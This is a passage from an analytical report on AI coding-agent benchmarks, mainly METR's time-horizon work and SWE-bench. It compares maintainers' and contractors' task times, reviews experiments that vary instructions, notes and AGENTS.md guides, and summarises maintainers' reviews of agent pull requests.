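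Designers can partly separate real gaps in a task's instructions from ambiguities that the project's conventions would resolve. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, it gave AI reviewers access to each project's code so that they could make this distinction. A researcher made the final decision, and this process marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken. Human engineers, who first judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution, marked 34.1%. The two groups may have differed for other reasons, but Brand and Denain faced the same question with SWE-bench Verified. They estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were faulty, and thought the lower figure more likely if one relied more on an expert's knowledge of each project's conventions. The number of tasks counted as broken thus depends partly on how much context a benchmark's designers expect a competent programmer to have.

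## Timing studies of insiders and outsiders doing the same work

The direct way to measure how much a project's context matters is to time someone who knows the project and someone who doesn't on the same job. METR did this with its own code for the 2025 paper on time horizons. Maintainers were five to 18 times faster than contractors, based on four pairs of times that Kwa and colleagues report in an appendix.

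### METR's own pull requests

Kwa and colleagues picked five recent issues from an internal code repository. METR's staff had to resolve these issues anyway, and the solutions could not have been in the tested models' training data. One issue contained two unrelated requests, so Kwa and colleagues split it, which made six tasks. They did little else to tidy the issues up, and kept tasks that no program could grade.

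Issue 1 is an error message from a data pipeline step that failed to save a chart, apparently because the folder for it didn't exist. Issue 8 consists of a title and one sentence, to the effect that the "hierarchical bootstrapping" doesn't reweight runs. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on many random resamples of the data. The missing weights are presumably the ones METR uses to stop large families of similar tasks from dominating its results. A maintainer would know that at once, but a newcomer would have to work it out from the code.

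GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all models from 2024, attempted each task at least five times. METR's contract baseliners have times for four of the six. Maintainers then graded the solutions by hand, as if they were reviewing pull requests:

- 0 if the solution was wrong and needed fundamental rework
- 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging
- 0.75 if they had quibbles but could merge it
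- 1 if they could merge it as it stood

| Task | Maintainer's time | Baseliner's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
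| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The models' scores are averages over five to 12 runs. The baseliner who did the second part of issue 9 had a slightly different version of it. The 113 minutes on issue 8 isn't really a completion time, since a maintainer would have sent the work back. Missing context can make work worse as well as slower, and comparing times shows only the delay.

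Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in 10 Python files, was the simplest of the six for maintainers. They took less than five minutes, while the baseliner needed more than an hour and a half. In about 30 runs, the models never produced a version that a maintainer would have merged. The closest was apparently one GPT-4o run that needed minor changes. Comments explain code to its readers, so the person writing them has to know what the code is for. This knowledge comes easily to whoever wrote the code, and it is close to what Naur meant by having the theory of a program.

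Baseliners and models fell short of the maintainers in different ways. The baseliners often didn't know the project's tools and techniques. Their questions, according to Kwa and colleagues, included "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data and the steps that process it) and "what is bootstrapping again?" The models had this kind of knowledge but seemed to handle the larger context of a real codebase poorly.

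The baseliners' questions make it hard to attribute the whole gap to context. METR's definition of context excludes whatever most outside experts know, and plenty of outside experts know what bootstrapping is, so a contractor who has to look it up lacks a skill rather than context. Some of those 69 to 113 minutes therefore went on things that a better-matched contractor would already have known, and the study cannot separate that time from time spent learning the project. A fairer test would have used people who work with the same tools every day on another project.

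All three models have long been superseded, so their failures don't show that a current agent would fail at the same tasks, such as commenting 10 Python files. The best of the three, o1, had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and the models in the November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues are about two years newer. The human times are still useful because the difference between a maintainer and a contractor doesn't depend on the models tested.

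### Whose time predicts the models' results

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the models did worse than maintainers' times would predict, and about as well as contractors' times would. They don't publish a calculation, but a rough one is possible from their figures. The time-horizon formula gives a model's chance of success on a task from the task's length and the model's horizon. The predictions in the table below are this report's rather than METR's, and come from applying the formula to the four tasks that have both maintainer and contractor times, with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example.

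| Model | Time horizon | Average score on the four tasks | Predicted from baseliners' times | Predicted from maintainers' times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 min | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| o1 | 39 min | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The formula's predictions are much closer to all three models' scores when it uses the baseliners' times, even with a slope of 1. The comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit, while the formula predicts outright success. But the gap between the last two columns is too wide for this difference to explain.

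On these four tasks, agents without the context they needed did no worse than an outsider's time would predict. This is weak evidence, partly because it rests on averages of very uneven scores. o1 scored 0.875 on the task that took a baseliner 81 minutes and 0 on the one that took 93 minutes, a gap that no sensible formula based on time would predict. Every model also scored 0 on the two tasks with no outsider time, where an outsider might or might not have done as badly.

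A blog post, *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, draws a harsher conclusion from the same study. It argues that most software development needs a lot of context, so predicting when AI will automate programming jobs requires comparing it with people who have that context. On this view, METR has measured the wrong thing, and designing tasks that need less context doesn't help, because it moves the comparison further from real work. The post proposes using tasks that need as much context as an ordinary development job, and baseliners who already have that context.

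The post is right that an employer would compare an agent with the employee who would otherwise do the work. But that doesn't make the insider's time the better predictor of whether the agent will succeed, and in METR's small sample it was much worse than the outsider's. Someone deciding whether to use an agent on issue 11 in 2024 would have needed both times. The outsider's 93 minutes indicated that a model would probably fail, and the insider's five minutes showed how little there was to gain if it succeeded.

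Checking an agent's work also takes time. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a run. If half of an agent's attempts are good enough, a maintainer would spend seven minutes reviewing for each acceptable change, which is longer than a maintainer took to do three of the six tasks. The review time for those three would be lower, because the easier issues were generally much quicker to grade.

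METR also had contractors grade some of the solutions. They took eight minutes per run, so outsiders were slower at judging the work too, though only by a factor of 2.3. The correlation between different contractors' scores was 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers, as we would expect if maintainers share standards that outsiders miss. But the maintainers of one internal repository probably talk to each other a good deal, so this result shows that a team can share standards, not how often teams do.

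### A ratio or a start-up cost

METR's four pairs of times fit a fixed delay at least as well as they fit a speed advantage of "five to 18 times" that applies to any task. With a fixed delay, an outsider loses an hour or so at the beginning and then works at an insider's pace. The two descriptions imply similar outsider times for short tasks but very different times for long ones. The calculations that follow use METR's times, but METR did not make them.

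The baseliners took 16.2, 5.65, 13.8 and 18.6 times as long as the maintainer (Kwa and colleagues round the 5.65 to 5.5), or 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer. The table shows how long an outsider would take if the gap is treated as a ratio or as extra minutes.

| Insider's time | Outsider's time with a constant ratio (5.65 to 18.6) | Outsider's time with a fixed start-up cost (64 to 93 minutes) |
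|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 57 minutes to 3.1 hours | 1.2 to 1.7 hours |
| 4 hours | 23 to 74 hours | 5.1 to 5.6 hours |
| 40 hours | 226 to 744 hours | 41.1 to 41.6 hours |

If outsiders take a constant multiple of an insider's time, a week's work for an insider would take an outsider between nearly six weeks and more than four months. If outsiders instead need a fixed amount of extra time, the same work would take them a week and an hour or two.

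The four pairs fit a fixed start-up delay somewhat better than a constant ratio between outsider and maintainer times. The largest ratio is 3.3 times the smallest, whereas the longest delay is only about 1.5 times the shortest. The three five-minute tasks have a typical ratio of 16, which would predict more than five hours for an outsider on the 20-minute task. Their average delay of 76 minutes would predict 96 minutes, and the baseliner spent 113. The ratios are also sensitive to rounding. All six maintainers' times are multiples of five, so they are probably approximate. If the five minutes recorded for issue 1 were really seven, the ratio would fall from 16 to under 12, while the delay would change by only two minutes.

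But everything in that argument about length depends on issue 8, the only timed pair in which the maintainer took more than five minutes, and there the baseliner stopped before the work was good enough to merge. The data fit just as well if outsiders need a fixed start-up time of 70 minutes plus 2.1 minutes for every minute an insider would need, which matches the average of the short tasks and the longer task exactly. A task that takes an insider four hours would then take an outsider about 9.7 hours, and a 40-hour task would take about 87 hours. The part that grows with the task would fit the recurring delays that Naur's account gives some reason to expect.

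The first part of issue 9 could have settled which of these explanations is right, but METR has no outsider time for it. A maintainer took 235 minutes. An outsider would take between 22 and 73 hours if the ratio is constant, about 9.5 hours under the mixture, and between 5 and 5.5 hours if the only difference is start-up time. One or two outsider attempts would have ruled out at least one of these explanations, but they might have been expensive, given that METR normally paid its baseliners for up to eight hours on a task.

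What a time horizon means for project work depends on whether we assume a constant ratio or a fixed start-up time. Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon, and its success on a project task depends on how long an outsider would need. With a constant ratio, it would have an even chance of completing jobs that take an insider somewhere between 52 minutes and 2.8 hours. With a fixed start-up time, those jobs would take an insider about 14.5 to 15 hours. Neither conversion applies to METR's own benchmark tasks, which need much less context than these issues did.

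If outsiders needed a fixed start-up time, rather than a constant multiple of insiders' time, the trend would also change. With a start-up time of 80 minutes, a rise in the published horizon from two hours to four would take the insider equivalent from 40 minutes to 160, a fourfold increase. When the published horizon doubled from 16 hours to 32, the insider equivalent would only slightly more than double. Horizons in insiders' hours would therefore have been growing faster than the published ones, but the difference would now be shrinking.

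The start-up time measured in people may not apply to AI models. If the extra 64 minutes applied to o1, every one of these tasks would have been beyond its 39-minute horizon, yet it did well on two of them. A model whose training covered DVC, for example, doesn't need time to learn what it is.

### Estimates and measured times on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues made a second comparison using SWE-benchVerified. The developers who checked its tasks had sorted them by how long they estimated a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. That engineer is somewhere between an insider and an outsider. METR's own baseliners made seven attempts on six of the tasks without that preparation.

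| Developers' estimate | Length METR assigned | Baseliners' average time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 32.9 min (four tasks) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 min | 131.6 min (two tasks) |

The outsiders took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on the four easy tasks, finishing only one in under 15. They took 8.4 times the assigned length on the easy tasks and 1.1 times the assigned length on the longer ones. If the ratio had stayed at 8.4, the longer tasks would have taken about 17 hours. If the outsiders had instead needed a fixed 29 extra minutes, as they did on the easy tasks, the longer tasks would have taken two and a half hours, which is far closer to the actual time.

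This is evidence that outsiders also need extra time to get started on projects other than METR's own, but it compares some people's actual times with other people's guesses. Developers may underestimate how long small fixes take. METR calculated the 3.9 minutes, which nobody guessed directly, by taking the geometric mean of the ends of each range. The lowest range gives 3.9 if it runs from one minute to 15. If the estimate for all four tasks had been 15 minutes, the top of that range, the outsiders would still have taken about twice as long as estimated, but not eight times as long.

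The mismatch affects METR's estimate of how fast horizons grow on SWE-bench Verified. Using the assigned lengths, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, whereas METR's own tasks gave 143 days for models released in 2024. A weak model's horizon depends mostly on easy tasks, so it comes out far too short if those tasks are really eight times longer than their labels. A stronger model's horizon depends more on the longer tasks, whose labels seem about right, so the trend line from weak models to strong ones would be too steep.

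The individual models fit this explanation. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.83 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, a factor of nearly eight. o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled about six times on SWE-bench Verified and 2.6 times on METR's tasks. Multiplying Claude 3 Opus's SWE-bench Verified figure by 8.4 and leaving o1's unchanged would reduce the six doublings to about 2.9, roughly doubling the doubling time. This correction is crude and, again, not METR's. The 0.83-minute figure is also uncertain, since it is shorter than any length METR assigned to a task in the set. Models may also have improved faster on SWE-bench for other reasons, such as having seen some of its solutions in training.

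Kwa and colleagues consider the 70-day doubling time probably too short, because the developers' estimates understate how long contractors take. That is right if contractors' time is the standard. But if the estimates were accurate for people who know the code, 70 days would be a fair doubling time in something like insiders' hours. The two measures would differ in this way if outsiders needed time to learn the code before starting. If the gap between insiders and outsiders varies with task length, it can change the trend as well as the level.

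### What the baseliners' hours contain

Neither comparison shows how much missing context inflates the times on METR's main tasks, which are meant to need little context. The 50 recordings that METR's staff watched allow a rough estimate. Baseliners spent a quarter of the time reminding themselves of things, so an insider who didn't need to do this, but was otherwise no faster, would be about 1.3 times as fast. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, instructions and submission often took 25–75% of the time, so an insider spared both would be 1.3 to four times as fast by the same reasoning.

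These are much smaller than the ratios on METR's internal issues, as they should be if the low-context design works. They could be too low, because an insider might also go straight to the right file, and the recordings don't show how much time that would have saved. They could also be too high as a measure of context, because they include time spent looking up forgotten general knowledge, such as how to forward a network port, which a maintainer might have to look up too.

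Other uncertainties in the human times are of similar size, such as ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for typical variation between people. Even the smallest ratio on METR's internal issues is more than twice that, and all four pairs differ in the same direction, so the gap there is unlikely to be due only to which contractor happened to get which task. Choices about the fitted curve matter less. Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

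ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals around horizons by a surprisingly small 14%. Earlier reanalyses had mostly ignored this uncertainty. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, lacked the raw data and so treated human times as known, but warned that the resulting intervals were too narrow. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a simpler check that dropped every task whose length was only an estimate. The projected date for month-long tasks hardly moved. That is reassuring about the estimates, but the check can't detect an effect of context, because the remaining times still describe people who were new to the task.

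ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias the public data can't rule out. Kwa and colleagues say they try to match people to suitable tasks. If the best people did the longest tasks, those tasks look shorter than they would for a typical baseliner, and recent models' horizons have grown faster than the published trend shows. Context could also bias the trend, in either direction, if outsiders' disadvantage changes with task length. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for the assignment bias, but testing the effect of context would require new timings by insiders.

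The overhead in the recordings may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between about two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for models. If reading the instructions takes a quarter of the time on one ten-minute task and three-quarters on another, the two tasks involve very different amounts of work. Overhead would flatten the curve only if it varied from task to task. Constant overhead would make the curve steeper, because it would squeeze easy and moderately hard tasks into a narrow range of times. Nguyen and Fithian don't test this explanation, and they assume in their analysis that human time is well measured and means the same thing on every task.

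Their other main result makes that assumption less important. They estimated each model's general ability from which tasks it solved, on a scale that isn't in minutes. After they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's horizons may therefore track a general ability, with human times mainly supplying the units. If so, timing insiders instead of outsiders would leave the models in much the same order but could greatly change how many hours of somebody's job each horizon represents.

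## Experiments that make tasks vaguer, messier or better documented

Timing studies measure the effect of context by comparing people who know a project with people who don't. Researchers can also keep the agent the same and change the information that comes with the task. They have shortened instructions, given files meaningless names, and supplied notes on earlier work or a guide to the project.

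Making a task vaguer by shortening its instructions is different from removing task context. If the user in the crash example writes only "it keeps crashing", neither the contractor nor the maintainer knows what the user was doing at the time, so even the maintainer would have to ask. If the user describes the crash in full, the report is no longer vague, but the contractor still doesn't know that the organisation wants a quick patch. Most experiments with shortened instructions remove details that a maintainer wouldn't know either.

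### Scrambled file names

One of METR's tasks is to search a set of nested folders for a fact, such as how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". In a messier version, Kwa and colleagues named the folders with random numbers and gave the files names like "final" or "my_file". They also removed the mention of the AR report and told the agent only that the answer was somewhere in the resources folder.

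People took 53 minutes on the messier version, compared with 24 on the original, presumably because the names no longer helped them. But o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. On the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the report was actually called "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase to search for, it looked more widely and found the report more often.

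Someone who had worked with these files would have known which report the question meant, so the original version depended on a small piece of context that the vaguer version didn't require. Based on the human times, we would expect the opposite result. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, the time-horizon formula gives a fall in success rate from about 60% to 43%.

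This result comes from only one task and one model from 2024. Kwa and colleagues ran about 100 attempts across the two versions. If they split the attempts evenly, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. They also tried several modifications and describe this one as the most notable. The test is a counterexample to the idea that whatever slows people down must also make agents perform worse, but it doesn't show that mess usually helps them.

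### Shorter instructions

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tried shorter prompts on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, in which experts compare an AI model's work with a professional's. The shorter prompts averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and how the finished document should look. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with these prompts, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that it struggled to work out the context.

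An agent can read data from a file, but it can't find out how a client likes a report laid out unless somebody has recorded it. The experiment removed both sorts of detail at once, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Patwardhan and colleagues also don't report how professionals would have done with the shorter prompts, and an outsider's results might have dropped as much as GPT-5's.

### Vague issues, with and without questions

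A contractor who gets a vague request can ask about it. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether agents could do the same. They had GPT-4o summarise each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with instructions to make the summary too abstract for an agent to solve. The summaries kept less than a fifth of the original words on average. Six models then worked under three conditions:

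- The agent had the full issue and the developers' discussion of it.
- The agent had only the summary and couldn't ask anything.
- The agent had the summary and had to put questions to a simulated user. This was GPT-4o with the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files to change.

In one case, the summary described a method that failed on byte strings (raw data rather than text) although a similar method accepted them. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method had failed, and the simulated user named it.

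All six models solved significantly more issues when they asked questions than when they had only the summary. The largest relative improvement was 74%. But every model still did significantly worse than it had with the full issue. The table shows how close five of them came to their full-issue results, and how often they chose to ask questions in a separate test, where they received a mix of full and summarised issues and were told that asking was critical to success.

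| Model | Share of full-issue performance recovered by asking | Asked about summarised issues | Asked about full issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | up to 80% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | up to 80% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 59% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 94% | 93% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was good at telling when it needed more information, whereas Llama asked about nearly everything. The sixth model, Qwen 3 Coder, never asked. When a neutral prompt merely allowed questions, even Claude Sonnet 4 asked about only 56% of the summarised issues. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may ask more readily. *PRAXIS* similarly warned about agents that don't notice what they are missing.

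The answers covered both how the software should behave and which files to change. An agent can find the right files itself by reading the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues on which it had learned the file locations and 38% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%, and Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the locations. The models chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty. Still, we would expect the smaller gap for Claude Sonnet 4 if better agents need less help with information that is already in the files.

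These results are better evidence about vagueness than about context. Most of the simulated user's information came from the original bug report, which any outsider would normally have. A maintainer with only the summary would have had to ask too. If an agent asked whether the organisation wanted a quick patch, the simulated user was supposed to reply that it didn't have that information, unless the issue or discussion mentioned it.

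The summaries also gave less information than most real vague issues, which contain more code and error messages. Real users may be less cooperative than a model that always replies. But the agents may have already known some of the missing details. Given a summary about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder used published standards to guess the intended behavior, and its fix was correct. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that such guesses inflated its score. Another paper, *Asking What Matters* (2026), measures how different types of missing information affect success and uses the results to train models to ask more useful questions.

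### Notes from related work

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, tested whether notes on an earlier task could stand in for a maintainer's experience of past bugs. They started with 1,100 tasks from versions of SWE-bench and found 376 related ones by following references between issues and pull requests. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt the 1,100 earlier tasks and saved a record of each attempt. Five agents then tried the related tasks, with and without the closing summary of the relevant earlier attempt. The summaries averaged 217 tokens (words or pieces of words).

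| Model | Solved without summary | Solved with summary | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7% | 23.4% | 344 s → 281 s | $0.67 → $0.55 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.6% | 23.9% | 349 s → 362 s | $0.31 → $0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 16.2% | 21.5% | 523 s → 455 s | $0.33 → $0.18 |
| GLM-5 | 18.4% | 19.4% | 801 s → 629 s | $0.58 → $0.48 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 19.7% | 22.1% | 691 s → 421 s | $0.65 → $0.46 |

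All five solved more tasks at a lower cost, and four were faster, but their success rates rose by only one to five percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 of the related tasks, supplying the earlier work in different ways. The full records were over 100 times as long as the summaries.

| What the agent had | Tasks solved (of 99) | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
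| No earlier work | 26 | 6.4 min | $0.79 |
| All the full records, to search itself | 26 | 6.8 min | $0.98 |
| The relevant full record | 27 | 6.0 min | $0.77 |
| All the summaries, to search itself | 22 | 6.3 min | $0.91 |
| The relevant summary | 34 | 6.7 min | $0.85 |

The summaries helped only when the researchers picked the relevant one for the agent. When the agent had to search, it found the relevant summary for 36% of the tasks and solved fewer tasks than it did with no notes. Like group B with Naur's compiler, the agent had the documentation but often didn't recognise which part applied. The researchers chose summaries using links that people working on the projects had made between issues and pull requests.

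Better search software recovered some of the benefit. With a commercial memory tool called Supermemory, the agent solved 30 of the 99 tasks, taking five minutes and costing $0.58 on average. But these differences are only a few tasks and could partly be luck.

Some of the notes may have nearly given away the answer. In at least 113 of the 376 related tasks, the same pull request had fixed both the earlier issue and the new one. Other notes may have been misleading, because Zhu and colleagues chose not to check whether the earlier attempts had succeeded. They also acknowledge that nobody systematically checked whether the related tasks were clear and solvable, so faulty tasks may account for some of the low scores.

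The summaries also came from an agent that was new to each project, so they could record what it had learned from the code but probably not what the maintainers were planning.

### Instruction files for agents

Many projects now keep a guide for coding agents alongside the code, often in a file called AGENTS.md. It typically contains a project overview, build and test commands, and some conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. A good guide should help if outsiders mostly lack knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been, rather than skill that can't be.

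*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with and without such guides. AI models wrote the guides for 300 SWE-bench tasks. Another 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had already provided guides, and the agents tried these tasks with the developers' guides and with AI-written ones.

| Tasks | Author of the guide | Average change in success | Change in cost |
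|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | AI model | −0.5% | +20% |
| Lesser-known projects | AI model | −2% | +23% |
| Lesser-known projects | Developers | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but the developers' guides did significantly better than the AI-written ones, perhaps because the developers included information a model couldn't easily get from the code.

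The guides changed how the agents worked. Agents used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the guide mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. But the overviews didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Many of the original issues behind Gloaguen and colleagues' 138 tasks were too vague to test, so an AI model wrote a detailed description of each task using the pull request and the finished code. The tests were meant to accept any solution that fitted the description. A guide stating the maintainers' preferences therefore had little chance to raise the score. The experiment suggests that guides add little to a well-specified task, but it leaves open how much they would add to the original issues.

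*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents' average time fell from 163 seconds to 130 with a guide, and their output fell by about 20%. A guide could plausibly add work or reduce it, since it may call for more checks or list ones to skip.

Experiments with newer models have not settled whether project guides help coding agents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on tasks from three projects. The agents had either no guide, the project's AGENTS.md in the prompt, or reference pages they could consult whenever they chose.

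| Model | No guide | AGENTS.md in the prompt | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) | 59% | 57% | 53% |

With so few tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

The guide for one of the three projects included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the guide and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. These results come from only five tasks and aren't statistically significant, but they illustrate what can happen when tacit knowledge is written down. Regular contributors would already know that the tests were slow, while a newcomer without the guide would find out by waiting for them.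 Knowing this saves time but doesn't improve the finished code, so a benchmark that records only success would not capture the benefit.

Khatri also examined four near misses, in which an agent's code failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. That seems right for some of them, such as a bug in an otherwise complete optimisation. It is less clear for a task in which the software was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent made it retry after a failure. Khatri calls this a choice of design pattern, but a maintainer might have been able to settle it in one sentence, much like the choice between a quick patch and a thorough repair. The project's guide didn't help the agents pass this task, which may only mean that the guide didn't cover this choice. Khatri accepts that a guide might still help if it contained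 a fact the agent couldn't infer.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that removing particular categories of instruction from the AI-written guides made no difference. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) examines the same question for agents that build whole Python libraries.

All these experiments add text, so they can test only for knowledge that someone has written down. If a note helps, the agent was missing something that could be documented. If it doesn't, the note may have left out the important fact, the agent may have failed to apply it, or the agent may have lacked a skill that no note could convey. Gloaguen and colleagues have good evidence that agents followed the instructions, but can't distinguish between the other explanations.

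For the same reason, the results are a weak test of the prediction that written notes would give outsiders only part of an insider's advantage. To test it properly, researchers would need to give maintainers, newcomers and agents the same original issues and measure how much good notes narrowed the gap between the maintainers and the other two groups.

### Messiness as a correlation

METR has also looked for signs of the problem in its existing results. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench on 16 features that they expected to make real work harder. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

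On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. Kwa and colleagues describe the 8.1-point figure as a rough linear approximation, and it can't hold for much messier work. A research paper with a messiness score of 12 would have a success rate 71 points below that of an average task of the same length, which would often be below zero.

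Three of the features are close to the idea of task context:

- The agent has to gather information it wouldn't be expected to know in advance, for example by probing an unfamiliar system.
- The instructions don't fully explain the scoring, and this leaves real doubt about the best course of action.
- The result has to be useful for its implied purpose, even where the instructions don't spell out what that requires.

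But none of the 16 features measures how much prior knowledge of the project would help. An unfamiliar system could be new to everybody, and common sense is often enough to tell what a product is for. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a small language model that meets every stated target but takes a minute to produce each token. People can see that this is useless without having worked at a particular company. The ratings also don't cover tasks that depend on an unwritten fact, because METR's collection excludes them.

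A correlation also doesn't show that messiness caused the failures. Messier tasks may be harder for other reasons, and the scrambled-file test shows that making a task messier can have the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues also chose the features partly because they expected the models of the time to struggle with them. They warn that this probably exaggerates the relationship, and that the relationship may hold less well for much newer models.

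Agents were worse at the messier half of the tasks, but they improved about as quickly on both halves. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in each half. This trend is more encouraging for anyone who relies on time horizons, because it is evidence against a plateau on moderately messy work. But even the messier tasks are self-contained, and progress on jobs that depend on knowing a project could be faster or slower.

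## Reviews by project maintainers of work that passed the tests

Most of the experiments with notes and guides counted a change as a success if it passed the tests. In a real project, a maintainer still has to accept the change. METR has compared test results with human review twice, first by its own staff and then by maintainers.

### Fifteen submissions and no merges

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. In METR's earlier trial of experienced developers working with AI, the maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the issues without seeing the tests.

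The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points), excluding several in which it found the human solution on GitHub. METR staff then reviewed one submission for each of 15 issues and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of these submissions had passed the tests. The table shows how often the reviewers found each kind of problem. Linting means running automatic checks for style and likely mistakes.

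| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours to do the whole job, so the passing submissions apparently saved about two-thirds of the work, not counting review time. METR calls these estimates very rough.

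One passing submission was a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. It worked, but the agent had written its own code to count the characters when stdlib-js already had a function for that. The agent had also added input checks that the reviewer considered redundant. The reviewer estimated that repairs would take 15 minutes.

The reviewers weren't maintainers of either project, so they may have been stricter or more lenient than the actual maintainers. Four passing submissions is also a very small sample. If half of all such submissions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about one time in 16. Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and high standards for tests and documentation. METR expects that agents might do better on these points in less demanding projects.

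The 38% success rate is also useful because it comes from tasks that METR timed with insiders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's usual tasks. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, the time-horizon formula predicts a success rate of 44% on a task of 1.3 hours. If an outsider needed another 64 to 93 minutes, as on METR's internal issues, the prediction would fall to about 30%. If an outsider needed 5.65 to 18.6 times as long, it would fall to between 6% and 15%. The measured 38% is consistent with the first two predictions but not the third.

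METR did not make this calculation, which treats 18 different tasks as if they were all of average length. Still, the result differs from that for METR's internal issues, where maintainers' times made the models look far more capable than they were. A likely reason is that stdlib-js and Hypothesis document their code well and discuss their decisions in public, so an outsider has less to learn. METR suggests in a footnote that these tasks should be easier than its usual ones of the same measured length, because it timed insiders on them. The opposite seems true, since a job that takes an insider an hour would take most outsiders longer.

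### Four maintainers and 343 pull requests

For a larger study in March 2026, METR hired four maintainers who could say what their projects would accept. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on pytest (a testing tool) and one on Sphinx (which builds documentation). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the set from which OpenAI had removed vague issues and unfair tests.

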